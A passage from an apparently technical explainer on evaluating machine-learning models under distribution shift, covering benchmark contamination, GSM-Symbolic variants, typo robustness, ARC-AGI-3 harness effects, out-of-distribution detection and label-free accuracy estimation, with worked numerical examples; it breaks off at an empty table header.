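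A model may score lower on newer questions because they are harder, so a lower score doesn't prove contamination. Suppose a model scores 85% on old questions and 75% on new ones. A second model whose training ended before either set existed can serve as a control. If its score also drops by about 10 points, the new questions are probably harder.

A question's recent date is also weak evidence that it differs much from the training data. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game released after the model's cutoff. The model couldn't have memorised that challenge, but it had also beaten the first Slay the Spire, and sequels tend to keep many of the old rules. One win doesn't give a success rate. Once new questions are public, the next model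 may train on them, so testers have to keep writing more.

### Variants of known problems

GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and called the result GSM-Symbolic. One template, which Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *LPDS*, is about cooking. It might ask how long somebody needs to peel and sauté 90 shrimps if she peels 6 a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes:

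90/6 + 90/30 × 10 = 45 minutes.

Another version might have her peel 12 a minute, sauté 45 in 17 minutes and prepare 180:

180/12 + 180/45 × 17 = 83 minutes.

The method is the same, but a model that had memorised the answer 45 would get the second version wrong.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each problem and tested 25 models. They found lower accuracy on the variants than on the originals and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models and found the evidence weaker than it had seemed.

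One reason is sample size. A model with 80% accuracy on the 100 originals has a 95% interval of about 8 points either way. The 5,000 variants also come from only 100 templates, so they provide much less independent information than their number suggests. Długosz and colleagues therefore fitted

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × variant + uₜ,

where "variant" is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and uₜ allows each template t to be easier or harder than the rest. They refitted this equation on 2,000 resamples of the templates. The effect of being a variant, β₁, was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models.

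If no model had a real drop, about one of the 20 tests would be significant by chance, so eight is too many to dismiss. The other twelve models may also have real drops that are too small to detect with 100 originals.

The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, which gives 5.2 for the first shrimp problem and 6.2 for the second. When they included this sum in the equation, the variant effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Harder arithmetic may explain at least part of those drops.

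They then changed the format of the eight worked examples in the prompt. Two formats used ordinary language, one with headings for the known quantities and the goal and one without. Two others asked for Python code, which a computer then ran. For five of the eight models, the variant effect was not significant in any of the new formats. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the effect remained in both language formats but disappeared when the computer did the arithmetic. For Meta-Llama-3-8B, the new language formats sharply lowered accuracy and produced many empty answers, so the smaller gap between originals and variants was hardly an improvement.

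Randomly chosen variants may miss the ones that cause most trouble, so Mondorf and colleagues search for them. For each template, they record a model's internal activations during 200 correct answers and measure how far a new response lies from these:

distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Here h is the average activation over the response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of h for correct responses. For Llama-3.1-8B, a wrong answer had a 74 to 80% chance of having a larger distance than a right one, depending on the data set. The search changes the names and numbers in a template, one blank at a time, to increase the distance. On templates from school mathematics, finance and engineering, the resulting variants lowered accuracy by up to five times as much as random ones.

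This is a worst case, much like the worst subpopulation in a test set, and the largest difference found was fivefold. The search may partly be finding larger numbers again. It also looks for the variants hardest for one particular model, so two models may get different tests.

Scores on GSM-Symbolic depend heavily on fine-tuning. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.9% as released, 70.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, and 79.6% with a method that focuses on the logical relations between quantities. Qwen3-4B scored 70.5% with the ordinary method and 78.4% with the new one. All the models scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the original GSM8K. These studies from 2026 cover open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so they don't show how much accuracy current leading systems lose on variants.

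### Scoring several versions of the same question

When every question comes in several wordings or variants, one average leaves out most of the result. Four measures are useful together:

- the mean accuracy over the versions;
- the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest;
- the minimum, which is the lowest accuracy;
- the share of questions the model solves in every version.

Suppose three models answer 100 questions, each in three wordings.

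| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean | Spread | Minimum | Solved in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 80% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 80% | 40% |
| C | 95% | 80% | 65% | 80% | 30 points | 65% | 65% |

Model A fails the same 20 questions with all three wordings. Model B fails a different 20 with each wording, so it fails 60 questions at least once. Model C does worse with wording 3, but the questions it solves with that wording are all ones it also solves with the other two.

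B is the least consistent of the three, although the spread makes it look perfectly stable. A is the best choice for someone who can't predict how users will phrase a question. C may be better for someone who controls the prompt and can always use wording 1.

With k versions and accuracies a₁ to aₖ, the share solved in every version must lie between

1 − [(1 − a₁) + … + (1 − aₖ)], or zero if that is negative,

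and the lowest of the accuracies. A and B are at the two ends of this range.

The share of questions a model solves in every version falls as the tester adds versions. If a model has an independent 2% chance of failing each version of a question, it solves 94% of questions in all of three versions but only 36% in all of fifty. With more versions, the spread of scores also tends to widen and the lowest score tends to fall, so results are comparable only if they use the same number of versions. Some models also give different answers to an identical prompt. To see how much of the inconsistency comes from the wording, the tester can repeat one wording as many times as there are versions and compare the results.

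### Typos and prompt formats

Długosz and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a prompt's letter case or separator, which has nothing to do with the question's difficulty, drastically changed models' outputs. The effect depends on the task, however. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested whether models could recognise what a user wanted from a short request. Among 28 models with reasonable accuracy on clean text, writing everything in lower case did no measurable harm, and removing punctuation did almost none. Typos did the most damage, but the loss of accuracy varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.3 points, Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.9 and a small DeepSeek reasoning model lost 25.9. Qwen2-7B, which had the highest accuracy on clean text (71.8%), lost 11.7 points. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B comes from a single random set of typos, so another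 set might give a somewhat different figure.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports early signs, from a small set of legal questions, that typos can change how models rank. Some models also didn't get steadily worse as typos became more frequent.

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added typos to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They averaged the results over five random sets of typos.

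| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words | Gap | Growth of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% | 15.7 points | 1.47 times |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% | 7.3 points | 1.41 times |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% | 4.8 points | 1.55 times |

GPT-5-thinking-nano has the smallest gap but the largest relative increase in errors. Most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typos, yet it made about 50% more mistakes. GPT-4o mini lost about 6 more points when the share of misspelled words rose from 5% to 75%, less than it had lost from the first 5%. This is hard to explain if every typo does similar harm.

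Typos might lower scores on MMLU partly because they disrupt a model's recall of memorised questions. To check, Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to avoid contamination. The losses followed a similar pattern but were somewhat smaller. Disrupted recall may therefore explain part of the drop on MMLU, but the difference could also arise because the two sets contain different questions.

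### Small models with known training data

Researchers who train a language model from scratch know exactly what is in its training data. They can leave out chosen kinds of text, much as strong cyclones can be withheld from a weather model's training data. They usually have to use small models and simple data, because training a large model is very expensive.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses this approach to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers train language models from scratch in DataAlchemy, an abstract and fully controlled environment, then test them on tasks, lengths or formats that differ from those in training. They conclude that such reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution, and that the steps a model writes mostly imitate those in its training data.

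*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) creates a controlled setting with iGSM, a program that generates school mathematics problems similar to those in GSM8K. The program keeps the full calculation behind each problem, so it can check a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Researchers can also train a model on short calculations and test it on longer ones.

Suresh and colleagues studied typos in the same way. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected these stories to contain essentially no typos. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how a word was split into pieces. They then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words, without changing the words' length.

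To see how typos affect a language model internally, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few features out of 4,096. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in the model's sixth layer than with clean text. The researchers combined the strength of unusual features with the autoencoder's reconstruction error into an "energy score", which averaged 528 for clean text and 569 when half the words had typos.

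The energy score was also useful for selecting training examples. The model's final loss was over 3% lower after further training on misspelled stories with scores in the top 30% than after the same amount of training on those in the bottom 10%. So the score probably reflects some aspect of unfamiliarity that affects learning.

The experiment shows that unfamiliar typos change a small model's internal activity, but it didn't measure task accuracy. The accuracy losses come from the MMLU tests, which were run on models that were almost certainly trained on text containing many typos, so a complete absence of typos from the training data can't explain them. The two parts of the study therefore support each other less directly than they first seem to.

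Experiments on small models are good evidence that a training method can fail in a certain way, because the researchers know what the training data lacked. They are weaker evidence that a large model will fail too, since it learns from far more varied text, which may include examples of the missing skill in another subject or language. Researchers could repeat an experiment at several sizes and with increasingly varied data. If the failure stayed the same, the small model would be a more convincing substitute for a large one, but if it shrank steadily, it would be unwise to expect it in the largest models.

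### New games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tries to test large models directly on tasks they haven't seen. It consists of small turn-based games, without words or numbers, played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The designers rejected a game as too similar to another if a single program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate programs.

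There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation uses half of the private games to test commercial models. The private games are deliberately harder and mostly use different mechanics. All of them still rely on familiar ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, so even a game that doesn't closely resemble anything in the training data is better described as partially unseen than fully unseen.

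Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them solved completely. The score depends on the number of actions a player takes:

level score = (h/a)²,

where a is the player's number of actions and h is the number that a typical successful person needed. A level score can rise only slightly above 1, and later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that completes the first three levels using twice as many actions as people gets

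(1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25/15 = 10%.

A score of 10% doesn't mean that the model solved a tenth of the games. Humans are said to be able to solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates that human testers' average score on the public set was 48%.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the four listed models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the private games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software connecting it to the games.

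### One model, two harnesses

That connecting software is called a harness. It shows the model each new frame, passes on the model's action and determines how much of its earlier activity the model can see. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compresses long histories, using features OpenAI built for the purpose.

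| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum reasoning effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 36 points. With the adapter, changing the reasoning effort changed the score by only about 3 points, and Astra scored far higher with no extra reasoning than it did on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

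OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI measured this itself, on the easier set of games, but did not train the model further. The original score was low partly because the model had to work out the game again on every turn.

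ARC Prize defended its standard setup by arguing that fair comparisons require the same conditions for every model, The Decoder reports. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a company deciding whether to use Astra would normally have OpenAI's memory features, so the adapter result is closer to what it would get. Both scores measure a model together with its harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol mixed the two conditions. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

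A harness can also contain solutions to the test. For the public games, the foundation paid researchers to build harnesses using three games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. OpenAI's memory features are different because the company also uses them in its ordinary products. To find out whether a harness helps in general, a tester has to try it on games its designers hadn't seen, just as with a model.

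### How quickly a test of novelty ages

Each version of ARC-AGI has remained difficult for a shorter time than the one before.

| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Below 20% until 2024 | 97.5% by July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% for the 2025 competition winner | 90.4% by July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% at release | 62.7% in September 2026, Standard harness |

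*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the early figure for ARC-AGI-1. The 2025 competition limited computing resources, so its winning score understates what the largest systems of that year could do. Even so, scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for about five years, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to well over half in less than six months.

The rise may have come from models getting better at working out unfamiliar rules, or from developers training them on games made to resemble the benchmark. Even if the private games stay secret, anyone can study the 25 public ones and generate imitations, so models can become familiar with the general format. The foundation says its official scores should cover only systems without special preparation, but it can't inspect a company's training data to check.

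Astra's results are hard to explain by memorised solutions alone, because its scores of 62.7% and 99.9% both come from games that weren't public. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even when they solved a game. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals.

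A new set of games with a different kind of screen, controls and goal would help separate the two causes. If Astra's score held up on these games without further training, practice on ARC-like games would be a poor explanation. The test would work best the first time, because developers could start training on the new format once they saw it.

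## Estimates made without labels

Every test described so far needs correct answers, but once a model is in use, these may arrive much later or never. A lender learns months after granting a loan whether the borrower has defaulted, and a hospital may never learn what was wrong with a patient it sent home. In the meantime, the people running the model have only its inputs and outputs. They can check whether the distribution of inputs has changed, check whether a particular input is unfamiliar, and try to estimate the model's current accuracy. These questions need separate answers because inputs can change a great deal without affecting accuracy, which can also collapse without any visible change in the inputs.

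### Distance from the training data

One simple measure of unfamiliarity is the distance from an input to its nearest neighbour, the most similar example in the training data. Testers often use the tenth or fiftieth nearest instead, because a single odd training example can make a strange input look familiar. They usually compare the model's internal features rather than the raw inputs, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. To choose a limit, they compute the same distance for held-out original data and take a value that most of those distances fall below, such as the 95th percentile.

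Plain distance treats every direction alike. The Mahalanobis distance, D, allows for the spread of the features and the correlations between them. Its square is the measure that served earlier in the search for hard variants of mathematics problems, with the mean and covariance now taken from the training data. Suppose there are two features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For an input at (a, b),

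D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

An input at (2, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, and an input at (2, −2) has one of 8.9. Both have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the second has a larger Mahalanobis distance because the training data almost never combine a high value of one feature with a low value of the other.

Mahalanobis distance, when calculated from a single mean and covariance, can be misleading if the training data form separate groups. If a model learned from children and pensioners whose average age was 40, a 40-year-old would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero by age alone, even though the nearest training example would be decades older or younger. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances also both depend on the features used. As the withheld materials showed, a network can place a new kind of case among familiar ones if it never learned the feature that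 distinguishes it.

### Why nearly everything lies outside the convex hull

People sometimes say that a model extrapolates when an input lies outside the convex hull of its training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. For a single feature, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. Nearly every new input lies outside the hull when the data have many features.

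Suppose an input has 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical new case lies about √100 = 10 units from the centre. The training cases' positions along the direction of that new case follow a standard normal distribution, so the largest of a million is only about 5. A flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, between 5 and 10 units from the centre, therefore separates the new case from all the training cases. The new case is outside their convex hull, although it comes from the same distribution.

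If d features are independent and standard normal, a typical new case lies about √d from the mean, while n training cases extend only about √(2 ln n) in that direction. Their convex hull therefore can't contain typical new cases until n reaches about e^(d/2), which is 5 × 10²¹ for 100 features. Real features are correlated, so the effective number is smaller, but image models commonly use hundreds. A detector that flagged everything outside the hull would flag almost all ordinary inputs. It could also miss unfamiliar ones, since a 40-year-old lies inside the hull of training data that contains only children and pensioners.

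### Testing a whole batch for change

A two-sample test compares a batch of new inputs with a reference batch. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time. For each value of the feature, it compares the share of each batch at or below that value, and the test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. For many features at once, testers can train a classifier to tell reference inputs from new ones. If the classifier does better than guessing on inputs it hasn't seen, the distributions differ.

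The distribution of inputs can shift even when every input is familiar. If a clinic starts to see twice as many old patients, a two-sample test can detect the change, even though the model was trained on many old patients. The test would probably miss one patient with an unknown disease among 10,000, because one case barely changes the distribution.

With enough data, these tests also detect differences too small to matter. For two batches of 1,000 inputs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a change at the usual 5% level if the largest difference between their cumulative distributions exceeds about 0.061. For two batches of 100,000, a difference of about 0.006 is enough. A busy service could therefore get an alarm every week for negligible changes.

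### Scoring a detector of unfamiliar inputs

To evaluate a detector, researchers give it familiar inputs mixed with unfamiliar ones. AUROC is another name for the AUC, the measure used for the sepsis model. Here it's the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. (Some papers reverse the roles, keeping 95% of the familiar inputs and reporting the share of unfamiliar ones that slip through.)

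Both measures depend on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose. Suppose a detector guards a chest X-ray model. Its scores on familiar X-rays have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on each kind of unfamiliar input have mean m and the same standard deviation. Then

AUROC = Φ(m/√2) and false-positive rate = Φ(1.645 − m).

| Unfamiliar inputs in the test | m | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
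|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new scanner | 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| X-rays of other body parts | 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| Holiday photographs | 4 | 0.998 | 1% |
| Half new scanner, half holiday photographs | | 0.88 | 61% |

Every row shows results for the same detector. Someone who tested it on holiday photographs would call it nearly perfect, but a hospital with a new scanner would get the result in the first row.

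Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm largely does. If 100 of 10,000 inputs show another body part, the detector in the second row catches 95 of them but also flags about 3,570 ordinary X-rays, so only about 1 alarm in 39 is correct.

### A large shift that did no harm

Even a correct alarm doesn't mean the model has become less accurate. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, measured both data shift and accuracy on Camelyon17, a data set of tissue patches from five hospitals. Their model, PathGen-CLIP, was trained on 1.6 million pathology images paired with text, but not on Camelyon17. It compares each patch with a short description of tumour tissue and one of normal tissue. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and the other two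 each used a different scanner.

For each of those two hospitals, the researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches, half of them with tumour. They divided each batch's distance from the reference data by that of an ordinary reference batch.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to an ordinary batch | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
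| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The hospital with the larger Mahalanobis distance lost no accuracy, while the one with half the distance lost about a quarter of a point of AUC. Two other distance measures put both hospitals at roughly 25 times the baseline. All the measures detected that the images had changed, but a distance doesn't show whether the change makes the task harder or easier. A different stain might move every patch far in the model's feature space without moving any across the boundary between tumour and normal.

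The multiples are also less dramatic than they seem, because the ordinary batches came from the same set that the researchers compared them with. Their distance from that set was bound to be small. Larger batches would make it even smaller, so the same hospital would probably get a higher multiple with 10,000 patches per batch.

The confidence index did move in the same direction as AUC. It is

2 × the average of |p − 0.5|,

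where p is the model's probability of tumour, so it's 0 if the model is always undecided and 1 if it's always certain. This looks promising, but 20 batches from one hospital mostly repeat the same comparison, so the study has only two independent cases. An index that rose or fell at random would match both with a probability of one in four.

### Changes that leave the inputs alone

Concept shift is harder to detect because the inputs may not change. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) studied this with a model that ranks up to 100 US shares linked to AI by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. A second model predicts how far off each share's rank will be. Its predictions had some value for individual shares, with a correlation of 0.19 with the actual errors. Adding Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances to its inputs did not improve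 the predictions, because the shares usually resembled those in the growing training set.

A day's average predicted error was little better than chance at identifying days when the whole ranking failed. Sanderink counted a day as a failure if the ranking correlated negatively with the actual returns. Over 1,865 trading days, the average predicted error had an AUROC of 0.55 for identifying these failures.

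The proposed explanation is a limit on any alarm computed from the inputs alone. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of inputs in good and bad periods, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The alarm's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates in the two kinds of period, can't exceed

(1 + δ)/2.

If δ is 0.1, the best possible alarm is right 55% of the time. If the inputs don't change, no alarm of this kind can be right more than 50% of the time.

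The same averaging worked well on CIFAR-10-C, where the damage is visible in the pictures. With 10,000 pictures at a time, the AUROC was 0.955. When Sanderink kept the pictures but changed their labels, the AUROC fell to exactly 0.500. Identical pictures produce identical scores, so this drop was inevitable and illustrates the limit rather than providing evidence for it.

It's less certain that concept shift explains the result for shares. A measure of how well recent rankings had turned out, which does use outcomes, scored only 0.51 on the same bad days. A correlation over fewer than 100 shares on a single day may depend too much on luck to be predictable. The two approaches differed clearly only when the target was the success of completed 20-day forecasts, where an index that included past outcomes scored 0.72 and the average predicted error scored 0.53.

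Early outcomes can help when final outcomes take too long to arrive. Sanderink checked the share rankings against 5-day returns instead of waiting for 20-day returns. When both checks detected a breakdown, the 5-day check did so a median of 25 trading days earlier. The test was a historical simulation on a list of shares compiled with hindsight, so live results could be worse.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

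A classifier usually gives a probability for its chosen answer, called its confidence. If the model is calibrated, it's right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. Its average confidence, which can be computed without labels, then equals its accuracy.

A model that is calibrated on its original data may not stay calibrated after a shift. In the earlier example of a disease that became more common, the chance that a person with the symptom was ill rose from 7% to 47%. A model that had learned the 7% figure would be perfectly calibrated before the change and badly wrong afterwards. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, note that networks calibrated on their original data are seldom calibrated on data from a different distribution.

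Their own method, average thresholded confidence, doesn't require calibration. It needs labelled validation data from the original distribution and goes as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the validation data.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases above it equals that accuracy.
3. Count the share of new cases above the same threshold. This is the estimated accuracy.

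Here are ten validation cases and ten new cases, sorted by confidence.

| | Confidence, in % |
|---|---|
| Validation | 99, 97, 95, 92, 88, 81, 74, 66, 58, 51 |
| New data | 98, 93, 90, 83, 72, 69, 64, 60, 55, 52 |

Suppose the model got seven of the validation cases right. Seven of them must lie above the threshold, so it can be anywhere between 66 and 74%, say at 70%. Five of the new cases lie above 70%, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. (With only ten cases the choice matters: a threshold of 73% would give 40%.)

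Other methods give different accuracy estimates from the same data. One uses the model's average confidence on the new data, which is 73.6%. On the validation data, average confidence was 80.1% and accuracy was 70%, so the model was overconfident there by about 10 points. Another method, difference of confidences, subtracts the 6.5-point fall in average confidence from the validation accuracy, which gives 63.5%. Without labels, the data don't show which of the three estimates is best.

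The threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For any threshold,

accuracy = share above the threshold − wrong answers above it + right answers below it.

The chosen threshold makes the last two terms cancel on the validation data. The estimate for the new data is exact if they also cancel there, so the method can make many individual mistakes and still give an accurate estimate, as long as the mistakes stay balanced. Garg and colleagues report estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across many shifts, but they also prove that no method can work for every shift. When Sanderink adapted the method to the share rankings, it had an AUROC of 0.47 for bad days.

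### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 2022, Baek and colleagues described a pattern called agreement on the line. When models' accuracies on original and shifted data fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree tend to fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can use it to find the line and then predict accuracy on the shifted data.

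Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of the original pictures and 75% of the shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 60%. On the probit scale, these are the points (1.28, 0.67) and (0.84, 0.25). The line through them has a slope of 0.96 and an intercept of −0.55. A network with 85% accuracy on the original data has a probit of 1.04, so the line gives a predicted probit of 0.44 on the shifted data, which corresponds to 67% accuracy.

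This requires several models and relies on the pattern that failed on Camelyon17. It also assumes that models tend to make different mistakes, since two networks that have learned the same wrong rule will agree perfectly even when both are wrong.

### Ten methods on 29 shifted data sets

Earlier comparisons of such methods mostly used artificially damaged pictures and variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods on a much wider range, with 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. For each data set, they ranked the models by estimated accuracy and by true accuracy, and computed Spearman's rank correlation:

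ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If a method orders five models correctly except for swapping two neighbours, ρ is 0.9. The researchers called a method effective on a data set if ρ exceeded 0.7.

The table shows two of the four methods with the best overall results. The last column counts the effective methods among all ten.

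| Shifted data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| Satellite pictures from later years and other regions | 0.964 | 0.859 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras at new places | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, tissue from a new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| CelebA, blond men only | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0 |
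| CheXpert, chest X-rays of ill women only | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

On Camelyon17, choosing the model with the highest agreement-based estimate would usually have been worse than choosing at random. No alternative was reliable on every dataset. One that measures how well the model's features separate the classes scored 0.747 on Camelyon17 and 0.782 on CheXpert, but −0.850 on a set of online comments.

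The size of the shift doesn't explain the failures, since nine methods were effective on NICO++, where image backgrounds change greatly. Yu and colleagues suggest that this shift mostly affects the inputs and leaves the relation between image and label nearly unchanged.

A high rank correlation (ρ) is useful for choosing among models, but it doesn't mean the estimates are correct. If three models have accuracies of 70, 60 and 50% and a method estimates 95, 90 and 85%, ρ is 1. An error shared by all the models doesn't change their order, which may be why agreement ranked models so well (0.979) on a set of cell images where their confidence was badly miscalibrated. Someone monitoring a single model needs to know its accuracy, and ρ is little help with that.

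The lowest correlations are also imprecise. CelebA and CheXpert each had 30 models, from five training runs for each of six combinations of network and pretraining. The true accuracies on CelebA come from only 180 images. A ρ of 0.052 is indistinguishable from zero, though some results for other methods, such as −0.922 on CelebA, are too extreme to be due to chance.

### Why confident errors defeat these methods

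In CelebA, the model must judge whether a person has blond hair. Most blond people in the training pictures are women, so a model can learn to use sex as a shortcut. It then classifies blond men as dark-haired, often with high confidence. Here is an invented comparison of two models on 100 blond men.

| | Above the threshold | Wrong and above it | Right and below it | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
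| Model that mostly looks at hair | 55 | 10 | 20 | 65% |
| Model that mostly looks at sex | 80 | 55 | 10 | 35% |

Thresholded confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 55% for the better model and 80% for the worse one. The more firmly a model relies on the shortcut, the higher its estimate and the lower its accuracy, so the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy can become negative. Methods that measure agreement between models fail for a similar reason, because models that have learned the shortcut give the same wrong answer. Another method counts how often a model's answer stays the same after small changes to the picture, but these changes leave the person's sex visible, so the wrong answer stays the same too.

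The failures could also come from a large change in how common each answer is, because every set with a strong shortcut contains only one correct answer, such as "blond". Two methods based on optimal transport assume that these frequencies change little, and they had some of the worst results. To see whether the change explained the other failures, Yu and colleagues tested five other methods on single categories from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These sets also have one correct answer each but no strong shortcut. The average correlation stayed between 0.64 and 0.79, which supports the shortcut explanation for those five methods.

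Labelling some of the new data is the best protection against confident errors. If a model's accuracy on that data is 80%, a random sample of 200 labelled cases will estimate it to within about 5.5 percentage points, whatever the kind of shift. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of choosing which cases to label. Methods that select a diverse set of cases estimated accuracy better than methods designed to estimate it. Random selection still has the advantage that its sampling error is easy to calculate.

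### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

Sometimes labels don't exist yet because the outcome hasn't happened. A music-streaming service that predicts which customers will stop renewing their subscriptions, for example, may have to wait weeks to find out whether it was right. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose taking data from earlier customers whose outcomes are known, changing it in the way the current data have changed, and testing the model on the result.

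Estimating a model's performance without labels requires knowing why the data changed. Suppose a model uses customers' recorded listening to predict who will leave, and recorded listening falls. Customers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a fault may have stopped the software from matching customers to their listening records, so that it enters zero for people who listen as much as ever. The two causes can produce the same inputs with different correct answers.

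The researchers simulated both causes and compared two existing methods. Importance weighting gives each labelled case a weight equal to its density ratio, which is how many times more likely such a case is in the new data than in the old. Optimal transport pairs new cases with labelled ones so that the total distance between paired cases is as small as possible, then gives each new case the label of its match. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1.

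| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records went missing for half of them | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well with the cause it assumes and worse than no correction with the other. When both causes were present, neither helped.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two changes separately. In their small example, 60% of current customers have no recorded age, and the software enters 33 for them. The researchers delete ages from the labelled data at the same rate and replace them with 33. They then weight the labelled customers to match the current ones on country and listening activity, which the fault didn't affect.

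| Country | Activity | Age in the labelled data | Age after the simulated fault | Left? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
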